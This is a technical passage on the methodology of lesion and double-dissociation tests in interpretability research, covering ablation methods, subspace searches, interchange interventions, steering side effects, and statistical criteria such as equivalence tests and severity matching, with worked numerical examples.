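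New items can differ from the old ones in more than one way. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for testing whether interpretability methods can separate facts about the same entity, has one split with new entities and another with new prompt templates. In the example above, the first kind of split would test whether the heads are tied to the cities in the discovery set, and the second would test whether they are tied to the wording "is in the continent of".

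The size of a lesion affects performance on both the task it should impair and the task it should spare. When Huang and colleagues let a method change more dimensions of the model's activations, it generally became better at changing the intended fact and worse at leaving other facts alone. A researcher who chooses the size after seeing the results can therefore move the scores towards the desired pattern. It is safer to fix the size in advance or report the results at every size tried.

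Random lesions show how much damage to expect from removing any components, which varies by task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by an average of 6% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and by 0.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The GSM8K figure varied a lot between draws (standard deviation 5.8), so a random lesion could look like a modest single dissociation by chance. The random heads should come from the same layers as A and B because a head in an early layer can influence more of the later computation than a head near the output.

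Finally, the code has to remove what the researcher intends it to remove. Each attention head produces its own vector, and the attention block then multiplies these vectors by an output matrix and adds the results:

block output = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₙWₙ

Here zₕ is the vector from head h, and Wₕ is that head's part of the matrix. To ablate head 2, the researcher must set z₂ to zero before this step. Zeroing a slice of the block's output removes a little of every head's contribution and leaves most of head 2's in place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares the two methods. Their estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

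### What each ablation removes

A head's output on an input x has a constant part and a part that varies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes the division in roughly this form:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

The constant μ is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and δ(x) is the difference between its output on input x and that average. The common types of ablation treat these two parts differently.

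| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | What the network loses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | μ and δ(x) | Later layers lose a constant they normally receive |
| Mean | μ | δ(x) | The average may be a value that no input produces |
| Resample | The head's output on another input | The information about this input | Later layers receive information about the wrong input |

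Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones into abnormal states. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats a similar argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. If a head adds 100 to the activations on every input, later layers will have adapted to that constant, and removing it may ruin performance even though the head carries no information about the input. The paper therefore uses mean ablation on the heads in a small model's first layer. This raised the model's error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that the outputs of these heads hardly depend on the input.

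Mean ablation is gentler, but the average can be an unnatural value too. If a head produces one vector for European cities and a very different one for Asian cities, the average lies between them and may not match any city. The average can also retain information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that when researchers average separately at each position in the text, the last position may occur only in the longest prompt. The average at that position is then the prompt's own value, so ablation removes nothing there.

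Resample ablation uses values that the head produces on real inputs, but can combine them with the rest of the network in ways that never occur naturally. For example, most of the model may be processing Paris while one head supplies its output for Tokyo. If the model then answers "Asia", its score can fall below chance, because the head's output pushes later layers toward a wrong answer. Counterfactual ablation is a version that takes the replacement from a chosen input instead of a random one. The chosen input determines what the lesion removes. Replacing Paris with Rome changes the language and the country but not the continent.

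*Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes another option, which is to replace a component's output with the constant that damages the model's performance least. This gives a cautious estimate of the damage, since any other constant would do at least as much.

Some findings hold across ablation methods. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five heads most important for GSM8K gave much the same pattern with zero ablation as with mean ablation.

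| Ablation | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |

Other findings depend on the ablation method. *Thinking Sparks!* compared heads linked to reasoning with heads from the base model, and often found that mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups. In one comparison, ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper relies on zero ablation instead, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

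The ranking of ablation methods can reverse depending on the test used to judge them. Mueller and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect match. One search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.28 with mean ablation and 0.29 with optimal ablation. But they also used counterfactual ablation to evaluate the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way. When they tried the search method on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, mean ablation recovered the true connections slightly better (0.78, where 1 is perfect) than counterfactual ablation (0.73).

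The result can also depend on the route by which damage reaches the output. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines a head that helps a model continue ordered series, such as Monday and Tuesday. The head affects the output both directly and indirectly, through later components. Under resample ablation, continuing a series scored 33% for the direct effect, against 10% for "greater than" comparisons. For the indirect effect, it scored 5.8%, against 11% for comparisons. Mean ablation gave nearly the same indirect figures. Researchers who measured different routes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which task the head mainly serves.

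A and B should receive the same type of ablation, because in Bullinaria's networks a difference in the type of damage could by itself produce a crossover. Repeating the test with another type of ablation shows whether the pattern depends on the replacement value.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

The choice of unit can decide whether a double dissociation appears at all. Suppose that two neurons carry information about motion, m, and colour, c, in these combinations:

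neuron 1 = m + c

neuron 2 = m − c

Suppose two neurons have activations m + c and m − c, where m and c represent different kinds of information. Removing either neuron damages both kinds. Half the sum of the activations is m, and half their difference is c, so if a researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, each new axis carries one kind of information, and removing one leaves the other intact.

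A rotation keeps axes at right angles, so it cannot separate two variables whose directions are not perpendicular. Suppose neuron 1's activity is m + c and neuron 2's is c, where m is the motion signal and c is the colour signal. The directions for motion and colour are then 45 degrees apart. A general linear map can still separate them, because subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's gives m.

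Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested all three kinds of unit in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input step by step while updating an internal state, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. Each network had 256 units and got more than 95% of trials right on every task. The main comparison was between the "Anti" task, which requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the "DM1" task, which requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

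They searched for a matrix Q that divides the internal state h into three parts:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The transformation Q divides neural activity into three parts. The part z_A should serve one task and z_B the other, while z_res holds everything else. Q could reorder the neurons, rotate the space or apply a general invertible linear map. A lesion consisted of applying Q at every time step, setting z_A or z_B to zero, and converting the result back into neural activity. Accuracy was then measured on 500 held-out trials per task.

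Their double dissociation index combines the four drops in accuracy:

DDI = max[min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0]

The two Δˢᵉˡ values are the drops in the target cells, and the two Δᶜᵒˡ values are the drops in the spared cells (the collateral damage). The index is the smaller target drop minus the larger spared drop, or zero if the result is negative.

In a further experiment, 10 networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal.

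| Condition | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The target drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the spared drops are 0.036 and 0.026. The index for these averages is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

Any positive index means that both target drops are larger than both spared drops, so the result also passes Shallice's comparison down the columns. A zero can come from a one-way result, general damage or lesions that do nothing, so researchers should also report the four drops.

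The size of the index also depends on the tasks' chance level. Saha and colleagues describe the index as approaching 1 for a perfect dissociation, but a network that guesses between two answers still gets 50% right. From a baseline of 87.2%, complete loss of both abilities would give an index of 0.372, so 0.278 is about three quarters of the practical maximum. Comparing 0.278 with an index from tasks with a different chance level would be misleading.

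For Anti and DM1, the results depended on both the unit and the activation function, which is the rule that converts a unit's input into its activity.

| Unit | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of the neurons varied much more during one task than during the other, so removing groups of neurons was enough to show a double dissociation. In the tanh networks, only 30% did, and removing neurons meant to affect one task also impaired the other too much. A more thorough search for the best groups of neurons raised the tanh index only to 0.08. Someone who tested only neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks have no separable parts for these tasks, even though testing subspaces reveals a clear double dissociation.

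In the motion and colour experiment, even rotations gave an index near zero, and only general linear maps separated the tasks. The index rose as the subspaces grew to about 15 or 20 dimensions and then levelled off. Saha and colleagues also tested the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal and the one that best predicted colour. Both directions predicted well, but removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the network's decisions did not depend on them.

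According to the abstract, content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the methods section describes a retrieval test for these models instead. For each image or sentence, the researchers found its nearest neighbours within each subspace and checked which property they shared. In the vision model Swin-Base, with a general linear map, an image's neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. For groups of neurons, the ratio was only 1.1.

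Retrieval shows that the subspaces contain different information, but like probing, it leaves the model's processing unchanged, so it fills none of the four cells. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose removing the content subspace to check whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements do not. Until someone runs that experiment, their double dissociations apply only to the recurrent networks.

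### Separations the network may not use

A linear map for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so a search might find two subspaces that give the desired pattern even though the intact network never uses them separately.

The map might fit accidents of the training trials, in which case the pattern should fail on new ones. Saha and colleagues used held-out trials to check for this. They also trained each map so that a simple readout could produce the answers to one task from z_A and the answers to the other from z_B, and did not directly reward the selective damage that the final test measures. However, they checked an approximate version of the index every 100 rounds of training and kept the map that scored best. The 0.47 for tanh networks is also the highest value across all the sizes and settings they tried for the linear map, so it may be somewhat higher than a single setting chosen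 in advance would have given.

Their controls provide stronger evidence that the search cannot separate just anything:

| Test | Index |
|---|---|
| Motion and colour, trained maps | 0.261 |
| Motion and colour, random maps with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Motion and colour, maps trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| DM1 and a version of it with a delay, best result | 0.052 (softplus), 0.000 (tanh) |

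There were 100 random maps for each network. In the last row, one task contains the other, since the delayed version needs the same comparison plus memory. The method correctly did not separate the two tasks. In the vision experiments, random labels likewise gave selectivity close to chance.

Even with these controls, the intervention could produce a misleading result in one way. Suppose that activity along some direction is nearly constant while the network runs normally, so the network doesn't use it to represent colour. Setting that activity to zero might still push the network into an unusual state in which colour judgements fail and motion judgements survive. Testing on held-out trials would not expose the problem, because the failure would recur on every new trial. Comparison with random maps would not expose it either, because only a particular direction has this effect.

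A researcher can test for this by replacing the activation in the colour subspace with its value from another trial, instead of setting it to zero. If the network uses the subspace for colour, its answer should follow the colour in the other trial. Another test is to find the subspaces with one pair of tasks and then lesion them during a new task that should need only one of the two functions.

The retrieval results have a related problem. Some of the vision maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Such a map can magnify a faint trace of style until it dominates the distances between images, even if the model's later layers don't use it. Saha and colleagues also found the separation with much less extreme maps, so magnification is less likely to explain their results as a whole, but this doesn't show whether the model relies on the information.

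### Interchange interventions

With an interchange intervention, the researcher can predict which new answer the model will give, which is more detailed than predicting that performance will fall after a lesion.

RAVEL, from 2024, was an early benchmark to test whether an intervention changes one attribute and leaves another intact. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copies the supposed "continent" part of its activations into a run about Paris, and asks which continent and country Paris is in. The continent answer should change to Asia, while the country answer should remain France. These answers test a target cell and a spared cell, respectively. Repeating the experiment with the supposed "country" part completes the table.

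Huang and colleagues score the two demands separately. "Cause" is the proportion of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the one for the other entity. "Iso" is the proportion of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays correct. The overall score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An average of this kind is less strict than the double dissociation index. An intervention that changes every attribute scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, while one that changes nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso. Both average 0.5, so a score near 0.5 is not evidence of separation.

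Distributed alignment search (DAS), one of several methods tested on Llama2-7B, learns a subspace by training on interchange interventions to change the target attribute. It scored 56.5% on new entities and 57.3% on new prompt templates. Intervening on its subspace for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Training the method to leave other attributes unchanged as well raised the scores to 60.1% and 65.6%.

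Even with that training, the method could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude, although it did separate language from continent. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs. This is some evidence that the entanglement is in the model rather than an artifact of one search procedure, though all five used only the activations for the last token of the entity's name. The results also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a test at layer 8 alone would have made the model look more entangled than it is.

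MIB, the 2025 successor, includes part of RAVEL and keeps a private test set so that researchers can't tune a method to the final questions. Half of the prompts are about the target attribute and the rest are about another attribute, so replacing the whole vector and replacing nothing should each be right about half the time. At the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, DAS reached 84% accuracy for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country, while replacing the whole vector gave 56% to 64%.

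The multiple-choice part of MIB has a particularly clear crossed design. Suppose the original question has options A to D, with D correct, and a second question has options Q to T, with R correct. Copying over only the position of the second question's answer should make the model choose B, the second option in the original list, while copying over only the letter should make it answer R. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce either answer reliably. Using DAS at the best layer, Mueller and colleagues got the predicted answer from Gemma-2 2B in 96% of cases when copying the position and 100% when copying the letter.

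Interchange interventions require pairs of inputs for which the researcher knows what the changed answer should be. This requirement is easy to meet for facts about cities but much harder for open-ended writing. Interchange interventions also share a weakness with resample ablation: the copied value occurs naturally, but its combination with the network's other activations may not.

### Steering and side effects

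Steering needs no second input, because the researcher sets the strength of a direction by hand. A double dissociation still requires two directions, each tested on both behaviours.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, made this kind of comparison for four properties of a sentence: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct label for every property. They trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most features corresponded to at most one property, so the features looked well separated.

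Steering gave a different result. For each value of a property, such as positive sentiment, they chose the feature with the strongest estimated effect and set it to five times its maximum in the training data. Classifiers on the model's final layer then measured how much each property had changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total of all the changes in unrelated properties:

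selectivity = |change in target| / sum of |changes in unrelated values|

Average selectivity was mostly between 0.25 and 0.33. For a feature that scores 0.25, the total change in unrelated values is four times the change in its target. There are seven to nine unrelated values, depending on the property, so each changes about half as much as the target on average. Some individual features scored much higher, above 1.

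They also steered pairs of features together. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00 in every case. They take this as evidence that the features affect disjoint subspaces, meaning subspaces that do not overlap. Yet the same features were not selective. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Steering | Change in sentiment | Change in tense |
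|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +3 | +2 |
| Feature 2 | +1 | +3 |
| Both | +4 | +5 |

The effects add up perfectly, but each feature changes both properties. So even after showing that A and B are separate directions, or separate sets of heads, a researcher still has to measure the other task to show that intervening on one leaves the other's task intact.

The strength of the steering may account for some of the side effects. Steering at five times a feature's maximum could disturb properties that the feature does not affect within its normal range. The classifiers also measure the model's final activations rather than the text it writes. A stricter comparison would steer each feature within its normal range, at strengths that change the two targets equally, and score the resulting text on both properties.

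## Scoring the results

In this invented example, a model answers 100 two-option questions on task X and 100 on task Y, so guessing scores 50%. Researchers test the model intact, after lesion A, after lesion B, and after a random lesion that removes the same number of attention heads from the same layers.

| Condition | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 85% |
| Lesion A | 60% | 83% |
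| Lesion B | 88% | 58% |
| Random lesion | 87% | 82% |

The random lesion costs 3 points on each task, so that much damage needs no special explanation. Subtracting each score from the score after the random lesion gives the net drop. (A real study would use the average of many random lesions.)

| | Net drop on X | Net drop on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 87 − 60 = 27 | 82 − 83 = −1 |
| Lesion B | 87 − 88 = −1 | 82 − 58 = 24 |

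This is the pattern of a double dissociation, and the two lesions are about equally severe. After the random lesion, X can fall 37 more points before it reaches chance, and lesion A removes 27 of them, or 73%. Lesion B removes 24 of the 32 available points on Y, or 75%.

If lesion B left X at 70% instead of 88%, the net drop on X would be 17 points, and the researchers could no longer claim that B serves Y and not X. The result would be one-way, because only lesion A would be selective. The columns would still cross, since X would be worse after lesion A and Y would be worse after lesion B, so Shallice's argument against a single resource would still apply. But both tasks might need B, and X might also need A. The double dissociation index would fall from 0.25 to 0.07 but stay positive, so a positive index does not guarantee that each lesion spared the task it was expected to spare.

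### Showing that a task is spared

Lesion A lowers Y from 85% to 83%, a drop that is not statistically significant. This does not show that the lesion spares Y, because 100 questions are too few to detect a moderate drop reliably. If the researchers treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.052

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −8 to 12 points, so the lesion might have lowered the score by as much as 12 points. This interval extends about 10 points either side of the observed drop; with 20 questions, it would extend about 23. If "no significant drop" counted as sparing, sparing would be easiest to show in the smallest studies.

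An equivalence test requires evidence that performance was spared. Before the experiment, the researchers choose the largest drop they would still call negligible, for example 5 points. They can rule out a drop that large at the 5% level if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the drop is below 5. Here it is 10.5, so they have not shown that Y is spared. To rule out an equally large improvement, the lower end must also be above −5.

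With a 2-point drop, the test would need about 810 questions to pass. The model answers the same questions before and after the lesion, so pairing the answers reduces this number. If lesion A turns four right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones, the standard error falls from 5.2 points to 2.4. At that rate, about 180 questions would be enough.

### Criteria from single patients

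A significant drop on X and a non-significant drop on Y are not enough to show a dissociation, though researchers sometimes infer one from them. The two drops can be almost the same size. For example, if a lesion lowers X from 90% to 79% and Y from 85% to 76%, with 100 questions on each, the 11-point drop is significant and the 9-point drop is not.

Neuropsychologists face this problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, proposed that a classical dissociation must also include a significant difference between the patient's two tasks. Later work distinguishes these criteria:

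| Criterion | Task X | Task Y | Difference between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Deficit | Within normal limits | Not tested |
| Classical, as Crawford and colleagues define it | Deficit | Within normal limits | Significant |
| Strong | Deficit | Deficit | Significant |
| Simple | No requirement | No requirement | Significant |

Testing the difference between the two task scores matters most when a patient has equal deficits on both tasks. In simulations of such patients, *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) found that conventional criteria produced false dissociations at very high rates, while criteria that test the difference had acceptable rates. Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, found low error rates for two methods of detecting strong dissociations when the simulated cases were healthy. Healthy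 cases are an easier test because they have no deficit that could be mistaken for a dissociation. In a network, the error to worry about is scoring a lesion as a dissociation when it damages both tasks equally.

*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that a dissociation logically requires only a difference between tasks, and shows in simulations that dropping the other requirements makes dissociations easier to detect. The altered lesion B fails even this criterion, because its net drops of 17 and 24 differ by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 17. A lesion could also pass the simple criterion while badly impairing both tasks, so passing does not show that either task was spared. A score "within normal limits" does not show this either, because it means only that the test found no deficit.

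Crawford and colleagues also object to treating the average and spread of a small control group as exact. The same caution applies to a small set of random lesions. With five random lesions, a new lesion has to score about 3.0 standard deviations from their average to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96.

The correlation between the tasks matters too, as Bates and colleagues show. If scores on X and Y have a correlation of 0.9 across random lesions, they nearly always rise and fall together. When a lesion leaves X one standard deviation below its mean and Y one above, the difference between them is 4.5 times the standard deviation of such differences. If the tasks were uncorrelated, it would be an unremarkable 1.4 times. In patient data with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84, Bates and colleagues found that researchers could miss large numbers of dissociations by ignoring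 the correlation.

Healthy people are not enough as a reference group because they score near 100%, which shows little about how performance on each task declines with damage. For a network, random lesions of several sizes provide that information.

### How the choice of scale changes the result

Suppose one lesion lowers accuracy on task X from 98% to 90% and on task Y from 70% to 58%. Which task it damaged more depends on the scale, because Y has the larger drop in percentage points but X has the larger drop in log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones.

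| Task | Before | After | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 90% | 8 | 1.69 |
| Y | 70% | 58% | 12 | 0.52 |

The lesion reduced accuracy by more percentage points on Y, but it increased the error rate on X fivefold. Both scales are valid, so a claim that the lesion "mainly affects Y" needs a reason for preferring percentage points.

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tested whether language models can lose comprehension and production separately, as people can lose reading or writing. Comprehension was at ceiling (100%) on one group of items, and production was at floor (0%) on another. As a result, the apparent amount of dissociation was just the difference between the two overall scores, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the result.

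Accuracy can also conflict with the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting its scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. On a two-option question, the model is right whenever the difference is above zero. A lesion that lowers it by 2 on every question can have these effects:

| Task | Logit difference | Accuracy |
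|---|---|---|
| X | 6 → 4 | 100% → 100% |
| Y | 1 → −1 | 100% → 0% |

The lesion looks perfectly selective when scored by accuracy, but equally damaging to both tasks when scored by logit difference. The reverse can also happen. If every question starts with a logit difference of 1, and a lesion moves half of the differences to −0.5 and half to 2.5, the average stays at 1 while accuracy falls to 50%. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide on the Mechanistic Validity website, notes that either measure can fall while the other holds, and recommends reporting at least two measures of behaviour.

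A result that depends only on the order of scores within each task stays the same under any increasing rescaling. Converting percentages to log-odds, for example, can change the size of the gap between two scores on a task, but not which score is higher.

| Result | Survives any increasing rescaling? |
|---|---|
| X is worse after lesion A, and Y is worse after lesion B | Yes |
| A reversed association | Yes |
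| A score stays exactly the same | Yes |
| A lesion lowers X more than Y | No |
| A drop is smaller than 5 points | No |
| The effects of two lesions add up | No |
| The size of an index or ratio built from the drops | No |

This guarantee covers each task's overall score, not the scores on individual questions before averaging. For example, suppose one lesion leaves the correct answers to two questions with probabilities of 0.5 each, and another leaves them with 0.9 and 0.2. The second lesion has the higher average probability (0.55 against 0.50), but the first has the higher average log-probability (−0.69 against −0.86). Because the order can reverse in this way, researchers should check that the columns cross on each measure they use.

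### Matching lesions for severity

The random lesion in the opening example removes as many heads as A and B but does far less damage. It therefore controls for the number of heads removed but not for severity. If X falls faster than Y whenever a network is badly damaged, lesion A might look selective only because it is severe. Comparing lesion A with other lesions of equal severity can test this explanation.

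Saldaña Ulloa used this approach in a lesion contrast, ablating one attention head, attention block or feedforward block at a time. He measured severity as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after each ablation, at the positions of the target word. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Because it reflects changes in the probability of every possible token, it favours neither comprehension nor production.

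Both abilities had graded scores:

comprehension = a − b

production = a − c

Here a is the average log-probability of the target, b that of a competing word, and c that of the model's top-ranked token. The production score is zero when the model would write the target and negative otherwise. For each ablated component, or site, Saldaña Ulloa tried to calculate whether the ablation damaged one ability more than the other.

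The index failed because a few ablations did far more damage than the rest. In GPT-2, the largest damage to production was more than 100 times the median. Rescaling the two kinds of damage did not make them comparable, and even a method designed to resist extreme values left one with 40 times the variance of the other. When two uncorrelated quantities differ that much in variance, their difference has a correlation of 0.99 with the larger one, so it hardly measures selectivity. Saldaña Ulloa built three such indices, and each had a correlation between 0.94 and 0.99 with its own production term. Under all three, the largest lesions in every architecture counted as "selective".

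Replacing the damage scores with ranks gave both abilities the same variance and removed the link with lesion size. But a difference between ranks cannot exceed 1, and with several hundred sites, chance alone produced a difference of 0.96 at some site, so no site could stand out. A more lenient test flagged ordinary sites because it required only that a site's damage be above zero. Saldaña Ulloa therefore withdrew the index for individual sites.

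A pooled statistic avoided singling out any one site. Across sites of similar severity, damage to comprehension and damage to production rose together, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.48 in three models. This does not show that the abilities are coupled, because both scores contain the term *a*. An ablation that lowers *a* by 2 and leaves *b* and *c* unchanged lowers both scores by 2, whatever the model's internal organisation. Changes in *a* accounted for 96% of the variance in production damage and 57% of the variance in comprehension damage. Removing *a* algebraically reduced the correlation to 0.13, and removing it by regression left a correlation indistinguishable from chance. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew this statistic as well.

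The paper concludes that no pair of scores based on a model's output can separate reading from writing, since both scores come from one set of next-token probabilities. The failed tests don't support such a broad conclusion, because those tests scored the same target words in two ways. Questions about continents and questions about languages have different answers, so their scores need not share a term. Severity matching still helps with such tasks, but it cannot fix scores that overlap by definition.

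### Ratios with a small denominator

Researchers often summarise specificity by dividing the drop on the target task by the drop on the others. In the opening example, lesion A's raw drops of 30 and 2 give a ratio of 15. Subtracting the 3-point correction leaves net drops of 27 and −1, which give a ratio of −27, although the result looks equally clear either way.

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, reports an index of this kind for a model that processes images and text. The model labelled photographs as neutral, happiness, sadness or fear/threat. Zhou selected 256 neurons linked to fear and set them to zero. Recall for fear, the proportion of fear photographs that the model labelled correctly, fell by 0.129. Recall for the other three classes changed by 0.005 on average, and the reported index was 27.

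There were 70 test photographs in each class, so the fall in recall corresponds to nine photographs. A change of 0.005 across the other classes corresponds to a net change of one photograph in 210:

(9 / 70) / (1 / 210) = 27

The index would have halved to 13.5 if the net change in the other classes had been one photograph larger, and it would have been undefined if that change had been zero. The difference between the two drops is much more stable, since the extra photograph would lower it only from 0.124 to 0.119. Zhou's index for sadness was 3, from a net change of four photographs in the target class and four across the other classes combined. This counts as selective because the index divides by the average change per class in the other classes.

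Zhou's controls are more informative about the fear neurons than the index is. The drop of 0.129 was well above the usual range for four kinds of control lesion, each drawn 20 times. For each kind, p was 0.048, the lowest value that 20 draws can give, and pooling all 80 draws lowered it to 0.012.

Recall has another limitation. A model may miss fear photographs because it no longer recognises fear, or because it has become less willing to use that label. A second experiment by Zhou shows how misleading this can be. It steered the same model with a direction derived from the fear photographs while the model assessed buildings after earthquakes. The counts below follow from the reported results:

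| Condition | Unsafe buildings labelled unsafe | Other buildings not labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 of 37 | 28 of 28 |
| Direction added | 28 of 37 | 18 of 28 |
| Direction subtracted | 0 of 37 | 28 of 28 |

Subtracting the direction lowers only the score on unsafe buildings, and adding it lowers only the score on other buildings. If these were two tasks, the result would look like a double dissociation, as with the cautious model.

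Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two classes apart from the willingness to give a particular answer. It uses the hit rate H (unsafe buildings labelled unsafe) and the false-alarm rate F (other buildings labelled unsafe):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater tendency to answer "unsafe". Adding the direction lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16 and d′ from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model became much more likely to call buildings unsafe and somewhat worse at distinguishing unsafe buildings from safe ones.

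### Many lesions and many tasks

*The Neuroscience Lens* extends the two-by-two table to a dissociation matrix, with one row for each lesioned circuit and one column for each task. One published matrix for language models covers 46 tasks. This smaller, invented one adds two lesions and two tasks to the opening example and shows net drops in percentage points:

| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z | Task W |
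|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 27 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lesion B | −1 | 24 | 18 | 1 |
| Lesion C | 1 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Lesion D | 15 | 14 | 16 | 17 |

The diagonal, from A on X to D on W, shows whether each circuit matters for the task researchers assigned to it. A row shows how much a lesion affects each task. Lesion D lowers every score by a similar amount, so it probably removes something that all four tasks share. A column shows which lesions affect a task. Three lesions lower the score on Z, which might depend on several circuits or might be easier to disrupt than the other tasks.

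Only two of the six possible pairs of lesions, A with B and A with C, are double dissociations, even though every diagonal entry is the largest in its row and column. Lesions B and C do not form a double dissociation on tasks Y and Z because B impairs both tasks. Lesion D does not form one with any other lesion.

An average would hide these failures. The diagonal entries average 22.5 points and the others average 5.7, which suggests four specific circuits. Lesion B's drops on the three tasks it should spare average only 6 points, even though one of those tasks, Z, drops by 18. Averages within a cell can also mislead. A 20-point drop might come from a small loss on every kind of question or a complete loss on one kind, and telling these apart requires separate scores for each kind.

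A large matrix also makes it harder to show that tasks were spared. Four lesions and four tasks give 12 cells that should show no impairment, and each needs its own equivalence test. If each test has a 90% chance of passing when the task is spared, and the tests are independent, all 12 will pass only 28% of the time. Researchers who want to claim that every circuit is specific therefore need more questions per task than they would for a single pair of circuits.

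## Why intervention studies often stop at one direction of effect

Most evaluations of circuits stop at a single dissociation, according to *The Neuroscience Lens*. The same website's *Case Study* covers one example, the indirect-object circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified in 2022. This circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that complete the sentences about Mary, John and the apple. The case study lays out a dissociation matrix of three circuits by four tasks, but only one of the 12 cells has an entry, for the effect of this circuit on its own task.

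Even that entry is doubtful. It records an 87% drop after ablating the circuit, but elsewhere the case study reports that 87% of the logit difference remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Ablating everything else tests whether the circuit is sufficient, so the result does not belong in a cell for a lesion to the circuit.

No published audit appears to have counted how many interpretability studies test the converse, so the claim that they rarely do rests on the judgement of people who know the literature. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited a related omission by looking for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an observed effect supports a particular causal claim. For example, a researcher who patches a head and concludes that it normally carries the answer is assuming that the patch did not switch on a parallel circuit.

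One coder examined ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen to cover four lines of research.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper set out its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could falsify the claim? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does a performance measure take the place of the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Two coders then rated 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a section on identification assumptions, but they did not read the main text, where such a section would be. They found that 19 or 26 papers substituted a performance measure for the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, so the exact counts mean little.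 Better evidence comes from the smaller audit, in which none of the ten papers had a dedicated section.

The audit did not count double dissociations. A paper could state every assumption without testing a second component, or run a clean double dissociation without stating any assumptions.

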